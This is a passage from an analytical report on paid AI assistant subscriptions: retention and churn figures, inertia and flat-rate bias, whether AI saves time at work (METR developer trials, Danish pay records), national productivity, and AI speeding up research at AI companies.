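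Differences between tasks could have a similar effect. In PYMNTS's *The Battle for AI Isn’t About Models. It’s About Habits*, ChatGPT leads in all nine kinds of task, with shares from 42% for shopping to 60% for writing, but power users are more divided. Among them, Gemini does better for finance and health, and Claude for complex documents and contracts. Someone who relies on one assistant for contracts may not see the others as replacements, particularly if she can't easily check their answers.

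Companies can also make it harder to leave. Nordqvist notes that a subscriber who switches may have to move saved conversations, files and ways of working. Google has gone further with Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, photographs, YouTube and searches. If this personal data makes an assistant more useful, a new rival without it will be less useful to that person at first, even if its model is just as good.

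The free tier matters as much as any rival's paid plan. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company with no competitors that offers plans with different amounts of advertising. In the model, making the middle plans worse lets the company charge more for the ad-free plan without improving it, because premium customers have less attractive alternatives. Some people on plans fully funded by ads gain, since advertising pays for a service they wouldn't otherwise get, while customers on partly ad-funded and ad-free plans lose.

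Competition makes this strategy riskier, since a subscriber who dislikes OpenAI's cheaper plans can try Gemini or Claude for free. It would work better if all the companies cut back their free tiers at around the same time, with or without an agreement. OpenAI intends to keep a free tier, but that doesn't guarantee its quality or limit how many ads it will carry.

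## How long subscribers stay, and what staying shows

Most people who start paying for an AI assistant stop within a year. Egan and colleagues found that the four biggest providers keep between 20% and 45% of their customers for a year. Faisal reports that, in the same card records, Netflix and Spotify keep about 70%. But about two-fifths of the subscribers OpenAI loses in the first year leave in the first month, and subscribers who stay for six months then leave almost as slowly as Netflix subscribers do.

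How long people keep a subscription is an imperfect measure of what it is worth. Some cancel because they have finished the job they subscribed for, and others keep paying because they forgot to cancel.

### The first year of a subscription

Retention is the share of a group of new subscribers who are still paying after a given time. Churn is the share of current subscribers who stop paying in a given period, usually a month. One can be worked out from the other:

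average monthly churn = 1 − (share left at the end ÷ share left at the start)^(1 ÷ number of months)

Faisal gives retention figures for the first six months, and 凤凰网 gives matching figures for a full year. OpenAI's retention falls from 65% in the third month to 55% in the sixth, so its churn over that period averages 1 − (55 ÷ 65)^(1/3), or 5.4% a month.

| Time since first payment | OpenAI: still paying | OpenAI: monthly churn since the row above | Anthropic: still paying | Anthropic: monthly churn since the row above |
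|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | 23% | 65% | 35% |
| 3 months | 65% | 8% | 50% | 12% |
| 6 months | 55% | 5% | 40% | 7% |
| 12 months | 45% | 3% | 30% | 5% |

OpenAI's 45% matches the top of the range that Egan and colleagues report. 凤凰网 gives 33% for xAI and 25% for Google, the lowest of its four figures, so none is as low as the 20% at the bottom of that range. The press figures are probably approximate, so small differences between providers shouldn't carry much weight.

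At these rates, half of OpenAI's new subscribers leave within about nine months. The average new subscriber makes 7.4 payments in the first year, totaling $147 on a $20 plan.

Faisal also compares AI subscriptions with business software, which has a median annual retention of 91%. As Lisa explains, that figure comes from a separate survey by SaaS Capital, and it measures how much revenue software companies keep from existing business customers. A company can lose many small customers and still score well if it keeps its big ones, so the figure is weak evidence about individuals with $20 plans.

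Netflix and Spotify are better comparisons, but their retention may look higher than it should. The card records start in January 2021, so they cover the whole history of ChatGPT Plus, which went on sale in 2023. Many people were already paying for Netflix when the records began. If the researchers count from the first payment in the records, they treat some longtime Netflix subscribers as new, and those subscribers are the least likely to leave.

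### Why the losses slow down

Churn can fall without anyone becoming more loyal. Suppose 100 people subscribe, 35 just to try the product and 65 because they have a lasting use for it. Each month, 60% of the remaining triers cancel, but only 3% of the committed users do.

| Time since first payment | Triers left | Committed users left | Total | OpenAI in the card records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 | 63 | 77 | 77 |
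| 3 months | 2 | 59 | 62 | 65 |
| 6 months | 0 | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| 12 months | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The totals come close to OpenAI's actual figures, although nobody in the example changes their habits. Churn falls from 23% to 3% only because the triers leave first. Of the 65 committed users, 45 (69%) stay for a year, almost the same share as at Netflix and Spotify.

Other explanations fit the same figures. Subscribers may grow more attached as they build up saved conversations and find more uses for the assistant. They may also stop noticing the charge. A retention curve can't separate these causes, because it shows only how many subscribers are left.

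If the two-group explanation is roughly right, AI companies differ from Netflix mainly in how many people sign up without a lasting need. That would be unsurprising for a new product that people hear about often and can try for a month for $20. Advertising to curious people could then lower a company's retention rate even if its regular customers stayed just as satisfied.

### Why other sources find that subscribers stay longer

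Several companies that sell spending data report much higher retention. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reports 12-month retention of 68% for ChatGPT and 57% for Gemini, based on YipitData's figures. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* uses credit card data and reports that ChatGPT kept 89% of its subscribers after one quarter and 74% after three. Anthropic kept nearly 85% in the first quarter, while most other AI tools kept 20% to 40% after three.

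Part of the difference may come from who gets counted. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* tracked people who were already paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Of the 40,857 who weren't also paying for Claude, 80.4% were still active six months later. The card study's six-month figure is only 55%, but it counts from the first payment, so it includes people who tried the service and soon cancelled. Most such people would have left before YipitData's count began.

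The fairer comparison is with people in the card records who had already lasted six months. They left at about 3.3% a month over the following six. If that rate applied throughout, it would produce nearly the same results as the commercial data:

| Figure for ChatGPT | Reported retention | Retention at 3.3% churn a month |
|---|---|---|
| Earnest Analytics, one quarter | 89% | 90% |
| YipitData, six months | 80.4% | 82% |
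| Earnest Analytics, three quarters | 74% | 74% |
| Moore and Moore, 12 months | 68% | 67% |

The sources may agree about settled customers and differ mainly over people who leave early. Only YipitData's six-month figure is certain to describe settled customers. Earnest refers to "paying ChatGPT customers", who could be new or existing. Moore and Moore refer to cohorts, which normally means groups of new subscribers, so their figure may match the others by coincidence.

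In January 2025, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* reported that ChatGPT Plus kept 71% of subscribers for six months, compared with 60% for Google's plan, 49% for the AI search service Perplexity and 47% for Character.AI, which offers AI companions. This older figure for ChatGPT Plus is about midway between the card study's 55% and the 82% expected of settled customers.

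Differences in when people subscribed can't explain much of the gap between Moore and Moore's 68% retention rate and the card study's 45%, even though Moore and Moore say their figures cover "the most recent cohorts". They were writing in December 2025, so anyone they had followed for a year joined in 2024 or earlier, and the card records include people who joined as late as April 2025. If half of the card study's subscribers had stayed at the 68% rate, the rate for the other half would have to be only 22% to produce the 45% average.

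How YipitData records subscriptions probably matters more. When someone subscribes directly with a provider, YipitData counts them as active for up to 400 days unless it sees a cancellation. It warns that it may miss some cancellations, which would make retention look too high. A person whose cancellation it missed would still count as a subscriber after 12 months. If Moore and Moore's figures follow the same rule, 68% is too high.

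The card study has the opposite problem, because some people who seem to have cancelled may only have moved the subscription to another card or an app store, or switched to a yearly plan. But people do this with other subscriptions too, and in the same records, Netflix and Spotify still keep 70% of their subscribers. Employer-provided access affects AI subscriptions more, since someone who gets ChatGPT at work can cancel a personal plan and use the product more than before.

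Returning customers make all of these figures harder to interpret. Suppose 60 out of 100 subscribers cancel during a year and 10 of them return by the end. Retention is 50% if researchers count everyone paying at that point, and 40% if they count only people who never stopped. Earnest reports that ChatGPT's average retention curve bends upwards, which it calls a "retention smile". The curve rises only when more people come back in a month than leave. Earnest also cites Dan McCarthy, a marketing professor who found that people who joined ChatGPT more recently stayed longer than average.

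The sources disagree most about Google's subscriber retention, which is 25% in the card study and 57% in Moore and Moore. The existing customers Google moved onto its AI plan would have little reason to leave, since they never subscribed for the assistant. Moore and Moore report that only 25% of Gemini's desktop users were still using it after 12 months, half of ChatGPT's share, although the two companies' paying customers stayed at fairly similar rates. That would make sense if some of Google's subscribers were paying for other things in the bundle.

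Probably around half of new ChatGPT subscribers are still paying after a year. The card study has the clearest starting point, but it misses some people who kept subscribing and changed how they pay.

### What an average of seven months means

PNC found that households with AI subscriptions in January 2026 had kept them for an average of 7.5 consecutive months, up from 4.4 at the start of 2024. The bank takes this as a sign that its customers find lasting value in AI. CBS News reported the average under the heading "Not a lot of churn".

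The 7.5-month average covers only households that were still paying at the time, so it isn't the length of a typical subscription. A household in its third month counts as three months, even if it goes on to pay for three years, which makes the average too low. But people who subscribed for a month and left are mostly missing, which makes it too high.

The second problem can be severe. Suppose one person subscribes for a full year, while twelve others subscribe for one month each, one after another. In December there will be two subscribers, one in their twelfth month and one in their first, for an average of 6.5 months. Yet 12 of the year's 13 subscribers stayed for only a month.

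PNC's average is compatible with the card study's much worse retention figures. If subscribers left at OpenAI's rates in the card records and the number of new ones grew by 150% a year, the people paying at any one time would have been subscribers for eight to nine months on average. AI spending among PNC's customers was growing at about that rate. A bank could therefore report an average of 7.5 months even if more than half of its new subscribers were leaving within a year.

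The rise from 4.4 months is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the average would have gone up even if people were leaving just as quickly as before. At the start of 2024 ChatGPT Plus had been on sale for less than a year, and by January 2026 the earliest customers had been paying for almost three years.

### Smaller AI apps lose subscribers faster

The lowest retention figures come from RevenueCat, a company that manages subscriptions for app developers. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives these figures from its 2026 report:

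| Type of plan | AI apps: still subscribed after 12 months | Other apps: still subscribed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Monthly | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Annual | 21.1% | 30.7% |

These figures mostly describe small apps, such as photo editors and study aids built on another company's model. Subscription Insider's *AI Apps Earn 41% More Per Payer but Churn 30% Faster* (2026) reports that RevenueCat's later analysis covered 3,519 AI app configurations and more than 50 million subscriptions. ChatGPT alone would make little difference to a typical figure across thousands of apps. Even apps without AI keep fewer than one monthly subscriber in ten, so low retention here reflects phone apps in general more than AI.

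The comparison between the two columns is more useful, but "30% faster" overstates the difference. On annual plans, AI apps keep a 31% smaller share of their subscribers after a year than other apps do, but the share who leave is only 14% higher (78.9%, compared with 69.3%).

AI apps also attract more people who only want to try them. At the median, 8.5% of people who download an AI app start a free trial and 2.4% end up paying, compared with 5.6% and 2.0% for other apps. Having more of these people would lower retention, as in the two-group example. Although people who pay for AI apps leave sooner, they spend more in their first year ($30.16 compared with $21.37), so leaving sooner probably doesn't mean they valued the apps less.

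### Where people go when they cancel

Most people who stop paying OpenAI don't seem to start paying a rival. In April 2026, only about 0.5% of consumers in the card records were paying a rival and not OpenAI. This seems to count against Egan and colleagues' view that low retention is a sign that subscribers can easily move between providers.

If OpenAI's subscriber numbers doubled in the year to April 2026 and people left at the reported rates, about 1.4% of consumers stopped paying OpenAI during that year. Even if everyone who paid only a rival had come from ChatGPT, nearly two-thirds of the people who left would be paying none of the four. This calculation is rough, and some of those people will have got an account through work or an app store. Still, the free tier looks like the main alternative to a ChatGPT subscription.

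Heavier users, such as people who pay for two assistants, behave differently. YipitData followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. Six months later, about two-thirds were still paying for both, 24.7% had kept only Claude, 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT, and fewer than 3% had given up both. Those who cancelled ChatGPT nearly always kept Claude. But the group had already chosen to pay for Claude, and it made up only about 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in the data. Anthropic also grew rapidly during those six months, after it released Claude 4.6.

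New models affect both kinds of leaving. The 25% rise in the month of a major release combines people who switch from another provider with people who resubscribe. Someone who cancels in March and returns for a better model in June behaves much like someone who cancels Netflix between seasons of a favorite show. The company sees a lost customer and then a new one, but cancelling may be a sensible way for her to pay for only the four months a year she needs the product.

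Nordqvist points out that customers who subscribe when a new model is released may not stay. A release can raise a company's sales for a month and lower its retention rate for the following year.

Evidence on the reasons people give for cancelling is thin. PPC Land reports from RevenueCat's data that cost-related reasons account for 44% of cancellations among productivity apps, the highest share of any category. The figure covers all productivity apps, with or without AI, and "cost" is a vague answer. A student who has handed in her dissertation may choose "too expensive" because the plan is no longer worth $20 to her. Someone who uses the plan every day may choose the same answer after finding a free rival that is just as good. Some people also cancel to protest a company's conduct, which is unrelated to how well the product works.

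Other subscriptions end because a bank declines the charge or a card expires, and these customers may have been happy with the service. Subscription Insider's *RevenueCat Data Shows Subscription App Growth Concentrating at the Top* describes failed payments as a growing part of churn among apps.

### Staying without deciding to

Most subscriptions renew automatically, so subscribers only have to act if they want to leave. Inertia is the tendency to keep paying, whatever the product is worth, because cancelling takes attention or effort.

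The economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used payment card replacements to measure how much inattention adds to subscription revenue. When a bank replaces a card, a subscription charged to the old one can lapse unless its owner enters the new details, so staying requires a decision. Cancellations jumped when cards were replaced. Nearly all subscribers would have renewed if they had still wanted the service, so many had been paying for something they wouldn't actively choose. Across ten popular services, the researchers estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, compared with what they would earn from fully attentive customers.

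A lapse after a card replacement could also be accidental, since people who still want a service may not notice that it has stopped. But someone who uses an assistant every day would soon notice, and if she doesn't resubscribe, she probably wasn't getting much from it.

A low churn rate among AI subscribers could still reflect inertia. OpenAI loses about 3.3% of its settled subscribers a month. The other 96.7% may have considered it and decided to stay. Alternatively, a quarter of subscribers may no longer want the plan but have only a 13% chance each month of noticing the charge and cancelling, which would also produce churn of about 3.3%. In that case, a subscriber who has lost interest would make between seven and eight more payments on average before leaving, or roughly $150 on a $20 monthly plan.

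Egan and colleagues' records identify both the card and its owner, so the card-replacement test should be possible for AI subscriptions. The test would show whether the people who stay are mostly satisfied or mostly inattentive, which retention figures alone can't.

Inertia may be weaker for AI than for older subscriptions. Nearly a quarter of OpenAI's new subscribers leave after one month, so plenty of them consider early on whether to keep the subscription. Part of the retention gap between ChatGPT and Netflix could therefore exist because more people have forgotten about their Netflix subscriptions. People who cancel ChatGPT Plus also lose less, because they can still use the free tier. But the free tier can't explain the whole gap, since Spotify has a free version with ads and still keeps about 70% of its paying customers.

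Free trials raise the same problem. Subscription Insider reports that trials of 17 to 32 days convert 42.5% of users into paying customers, compared with 25.5% for trials shorter than four days. A longer trial gives people more time to discover that an app is useful, but also to forget that it will start charging them.

### Paying for more than one uses

People who pay attention to their subscriptions can also overpay because of flat-rate bias, which means choosing a fixed monthly fee when paying by use would cost less. The best-known evidence comes from Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, who followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members with a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit. A ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit.

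A large part of the explanation was that people overestimated how often they would go. Surveyed gym users expected to go more than twice as often as members actually went. Members were also slow to leave. On average, their memberships ended more than two full months after their last visit, which cost them $187 in fees.

Gym memberships are an imperfect comparison for AI subscriptions. Going to the gym takes willpower, while most people open an assistant to avoid effort, so AI subscribers may be better at predicting their use. The comparison fits better for someone who subscribes in January to learn Spanish or programming. Light gym users can buy a pass instead of a membership, whereas light ChatGPT users can pay nothing. An AI subscriber who never needs more than the free tier offers is therefore worse off than the gym member, who had to pay something to get in.

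Few public figures show how much AI subscribers use their plans. Moore and Moore report that 36% of ChatGPT's monthly users open it on a given day, compared with 21% for Gemini. That is about 11 days a month for the average ChatGPT user and six for Gemini, but these figures include free users, who are the great majority. Anthropic gave a better clue in 2025, when it said it expected its new weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, so most subscribers were using much less than they were entitled to.

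Unused capacity can still be worth paying for. Some people pay, as they would for insurance, to avoid hitting a limit in the middle of something important. A fixed fee also saves them from thinking about the cost of each question. Early ChatGPT Plus subscribers had another reason not to cancel in a quiet month. OpenAI had to pause new subscriptions when demand overwhelmed its systems, according to PYMNTS, so anyone who had left would have had to wait to rejoin.

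That reason is much weaker when people can resubscribe in a few minutes. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and the paid version is worth $50 a month more than the free tier to someone in three busy months and nothing extra in the other nine. If she subscribes only in the busy months, she pays $60 for $150 of value and gains $90. If she subscribes all year, she pays $240 for the same value and loses $90. Paying all year would make sense only if never having to resubscribe were worth at least $180 to her.

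At the other extreme, some subscribers use far more than they pay for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200 plan because people used it much more than expected. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits, it said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models. McCarthy sees Anthropic's peak-hour restrictions as a sign of how expensive it is to serve demanding customers well, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School (2026).

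Light users help pay for heavy ones under any flat fee, so a company's costs depend on which subscribers stay. Suppose 90 out of 100 subscribers to a $20-a-month plan cost $8 a month each to serve, and the other 10 cost $84.50 each. The average cost is $15.65, so the company makes money. If 40 of the light users, who had stayed only out of inertia, realize the free tier is enough and cancel, the average cost for the remaining 60 rises to $20.75, and the company loses money on the plan.

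### A satisfied customer who leaves and a forgetful one who stays

Two hypothetical subscribers each buy a $20 monthly plan. The first is a student finishing a thesis who values the paid version at $60 a month more than the free tier. She cancels after two months, when she hands in the thesis. The second values the paid version at $30 more than the free tier in his first month, then stops using it and doesn't notice the charge for the rest of the year.

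| | Student | Forgetful subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Months paid | 2 | 12 |
| Total paid | $40 | $240 |
| Value beyond the free tier | $120 | $30 |
| Gain or loss from subscribing | +$80 | −$210 |
| Still paying in month 12 | No | Yes |

In the company's figures, the student is one of the 55% who left within a year and the forgetful subscriber is one of the 45% who stayed. Telling such people apart would require records of both what subscribers pay and how they use the plan, which the AI companies have.

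## Whether AI tools save time and raise output at work

An AI subscription doesn't have to save much time at work to be worth its price. For someone who values an hour at $40, a $20 monthly plan pays for itself if it saves 30 minutes a month, or less than a minute and a half per working day. Most workplace studies can't detect a saving that small. Subscribers may not notice it either, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In one trial, software developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

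### The break-even sum

To be worth its price, a plan has to save the subscriber a number of hours each month equal to its monthly price divided by what an hour is worth to them. The last column compares that time with a full-time month of 173 hours.

| Monthly price | If an hour is worth $20 | If an hour is worth $40 | If an hour is worth $80 | Share of working time at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
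| $8 | 24 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.1% |
| $20 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.3% |
| $100 | 5 hours | 2½ hours | 1¼ hours | 1.4% |
| $200 | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2½ hours | 2.9% |

Only the time a paid subscription saves beyond the free version counts toward whether it is worth its price. If the free version of ChatGPT saves someone six hours a month and the paid version saves six hours and 20 minutes, upgrading saves her another 20 minutes, worth about $13. She would be right not to pay $20 for the upgrade, even though she would report in a survey that AI saves her six hours.

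An hour saved isn't always worth an hour's pay. A freelancer who fills the time with extra work at $40 an hour keeps $28 of it if she pays 30% tax, so she needs to save 43 minutes to cover the subscription, or less if she can deduct it as a business expense. A salaried employee earns nothing extra by finishing a report early, so she gains only if she keeps the time for herself, finds the work more pleasant or eventually earns more as a result.

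### Why a useful saving can escape a study

The most direct test of a subscription would give a random half of volunteers a paid plan, leave the other half on the free tier and compare how much work they get done. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

people per group = 15.7 × (spread in output ÷ effect)²

Suppose people's output has a standard deviation of 20% and the paid plan adds 0.3%, just enough to cover its price. A study would need about 70,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing each person's output with their own earlier output would reduce that number, but probably not to one that most researchers could afford. If the plan added 3%, about 700 people in each group would be enough.

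Trials of this kind seem to be very rare. The best-known workplace studies compare using AI with not using it, so they can show whether the tools save time but not how much of the saving depends on paying for them.

### What workers say they save

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) report in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* that workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their work hours in the previous week. That is about two hours and ten minutes in a 40-hour week, or $374 a month at $40 an hour. If a free tier already saved someone that much, a $20-a-month plan would have to increase that saving by about 5% to cover its price.

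In its summary of the same November 2024 survey, the think tank ITIF (2025) reports that 20.5% of people who had used AI in the past week saved four hours or more, compared with 33.5% of daily users.

The economists have continued to run the survey every quarter. The first three rows below come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The last row is the third divided by the first, which assumes that AI users work average hours.

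| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Share of hours saved per user | 5.7% | 5.6% |

The total time saved rose because more people used AI, while the time saved per user hardly changed even though the models improved greatly. Newer users may use AI less than earlier adopters, which would lower the average. The survey also appears to group together everyone who saves four hours or more, so it could miss growing gains among heavy users.

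Savings also depend on how much of a job people use AI for. In 2026, the work that AI helped with took 6.3% of all hours, and by the workers' own estimates it would have taken about 8.5% without AI. Even if AI had done all of that work instantly, it would have saved only about 8.5%.

All these figures depend on workers' guesses about how long the same work would have taken without AI, and those guesses can be badly wrong.

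### Developers who felt faster than they were

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested such guesses in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

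On average, a task that took the developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. They had predicted 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed the task took about 80 with AI.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible contributors to the slowdown, including the projects' high quality standards and the developers' limited experience with AI tools. Developers may mistakenly think AI saved them time because they remember the minute in which it wrote the code better than the half hour they spent correcting it. Reading a draft may also feel easier than writing one. If the work is less tiring, a developer could reasonably pay for AI even if it saves no time.

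The slowdown finding is out of date, since those Claude models are several generations old. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, and earlier experiments found that chatbots help less experienced workers most. But the gap between how fast people feel they work with AI and how fast they actually work could easily persist, because a better model doesn't make it easier to guess how long a task would have taken without it.

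### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The data covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial and developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
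| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, though neither rules out a small slowdown. The narrowest of the three intervals is 24 percentage points wide, about 80 times the time saving needed to cover the price of a $20 plan.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part, which made the results unreliable. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* wrongly reports that these refusals prevented METR from repeating its study. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish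 in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

A study can miss most of the time AI saves if participants leave out a few tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, so all ten take 78 hours instead of 100, a saving of 22%. If she keeps those two tasks out of the study, the measured saving will be only 5%.

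METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Even so, the refusals are rare evidence of how much money people will give up to keep using AI. Ten hours in the study paid $500, and about five of those hours would be without AI. A developer who planned to do the work anyway, and refused only because of the AI rule, was turning down about $100 for each hour without AI. Some of that value may come from enjoying AI rather than working faster. One developer from the first trial, who was torn about returning, told METR, "I really like using AI!"

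Agents have also made it harder to time work. If a developer gives an agent a task and works on something else for an hour, that hour could count towards either task or both. METR is considering several new designs, including giving everyone the same task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) tested an earlier tool, GitHub Copilot, this way by having programmers build a web server as quickly as possible. Participants in such a trial can't hold back their favourite tasks, but their speed at building one small program is a poor guide to their speed in a normal week's work.

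### Pay and hours in Danish records

Even when AI saves time, workers may not earn more. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development.

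The researchers compared how pay had changed since ChatGPT's launch for chatbot users and for similar people who didn't use chatbots. Their estimates of the effect on earnings, wages and hours were all close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains.

Even a 2% pay rise would give a full-time worker on $40 an hour an extra $139 a month before tax, about seven times the price of a standard plan. The Danish study shows that large average pay rises are very unlikely, but it could easily miss a rise big enough to cover a subscription.

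The results are also becoming dated, because the records end in December 2024, before today's agents were available. Most of the workers negotiate pay once a year, so by then they had only had about two chances to turn any gains into higher pay.

Some people may benefit from chatbots by changing jobs. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give people access to expertise they would otherwise lack. The pattern could also arise because ambitious people are quicker to try new tools and to change jobs.

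Employer support seems to matter too. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both the tools and training, 28% of workers used chatbots daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Where employers did none of this, about 7% used them daily. Someone who buys her own plan because her employer offers nothing may save less time than someone with the same model whose employer supports its use. But employers may also give more support where chatbots suit the work better, so support probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

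### Where the saved time goes

AI can save employees time without raising their pay or improving their company's financial results. For example, an employee who earns $40 an hour might use AI to write her reports and spend 10 fewer hours a month drafting them.

| What she does with the 10 hours | Hours | Who gains | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and corrects the AI's work | 3 | Nobody | No change |
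| Takes longer breaks and finishes earlier | 2 | She gains $80 | No change |
| Does other tasks | 5 | Her employer gains up to $200 | Up to 2.9% more output |

If the employee pays for a $20 monthly plan herself, she is $60 better off and her employer gains up to $200. If she also spends her two free hours on work for her employer, she loses $20 a month and her employer gains up to $280. An assistant can therefore raise output and still be a bad purchase for the employee who pays for it.

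In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. AI also created new work, such as reviewing its output and writing rules for its use. About 17% of users whose employers actively promoted chatbots had taken on such tasks, compared with 8% of other users.

There is less evidence that people take the saved time as leisure. When researchers paid Americans to give up AI assistants for two weeks, their working time didn't change significantly, so the assistants probably hadn't been letting them finish much earlier. But people can also take leisure during the working day, and neither that experiment nor the Danish records would necessarily show it.

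More activity doesn't always mean more useful output. An employee who can write a report in half the time may write twice as many, including some that nobody reads. According to The Next Web, Amazon and Uber found that processing more text with AI didn't get more work done. Amazon scrapped a leaderboard that ranked AI use, and Uber spent its AI budget in four months.

Larger gains may require companies to reorganise the work. If AI halves the time it takes to draft a contract but the contract still waits a week for a manager's signature, the client gets it only slightly sooner. Rinehart (2026) gave a US Senate committee the older example of factory electrification. Before electrification, factories were arranged around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign.

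### Why national productivity has barely changed

*Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) reports that American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimates that it has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 (cited in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Growth was faster in the years when AI assistants spread, but economists disagree about how much AI contributed.

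Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far. They think the recent improvement mostly reflects changes that began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears once the data are adjusted for how intensively businesses use their existing resources. By contrast, Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a Stanford expert's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from their earlier investment in AI.

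In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) takes a middle position. He said in November that AI was beginning to raise productivity slightly but that the signs were "debatable and not large". In July he had estimated that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019.

Furman's estimate of half a point is compatible with workers' reports that AI was saving 2.2% of all work hours by mid-2026. Together, the two figures would mean that a little under a quarter of the reported saving had become measured output. The rest could have gone to checking, leisure or less valuable tasks, or workers may have overestimated how much time they saved.

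Even if every reported time saving were real and put to productive use, the effect would be hard to see in national statistics. The share of hours saved rose by 0.6 percentage points in seven quarters, or about a third of a point a year. Recessions, changes in who is working and later data revisions can all move annual productivity growth by more than that.

Furman attributes the small effect to companies being at different stages. Most have not yet used AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it, which adds hours before it adds output. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and are seeing large gains. For example, if 60% of companies see no change, 30% lose 1% and 10% gain 8%, average productivity rises by only 0.5%. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because productivity dips while companies invest in learning and rises later.

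### Twice the speed at an AI company

AI has had a much larger effect inside the companies that develop it. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

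That month, OpenAI also reported that its agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on models in training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

These results are compatible with Furman's because they measure something different. METR estimated how quickly one company's models are improving, while national productivity is the whole economy's output per hour worked. If an industry that produces 0.2% of national output doubled its output with the same workers, national productivity would rise by about 0.2%. Better models could eventually have a much larger effect, but only once people in other industries use them to produce more.

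AI researchers also use far more AI than a typical subscriber. Some run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen, compared with $20 a month for a subscriber on a $20 plan. They also specialize in the technology, and much of their work is code, which they can often test automatically.

Even at Anthropic, much of the time AI tools save doesn't seem to lead to faster progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more work researchers must be getting done for progress to double. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve at two to three times the old rate for overall progress to double.

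Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments, as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of discovery requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate for doubling to about ten times as much labour because the easiest discoveries come first. So in her model, researchers work about ten times as fast, but AI systems improve only twice as fast.

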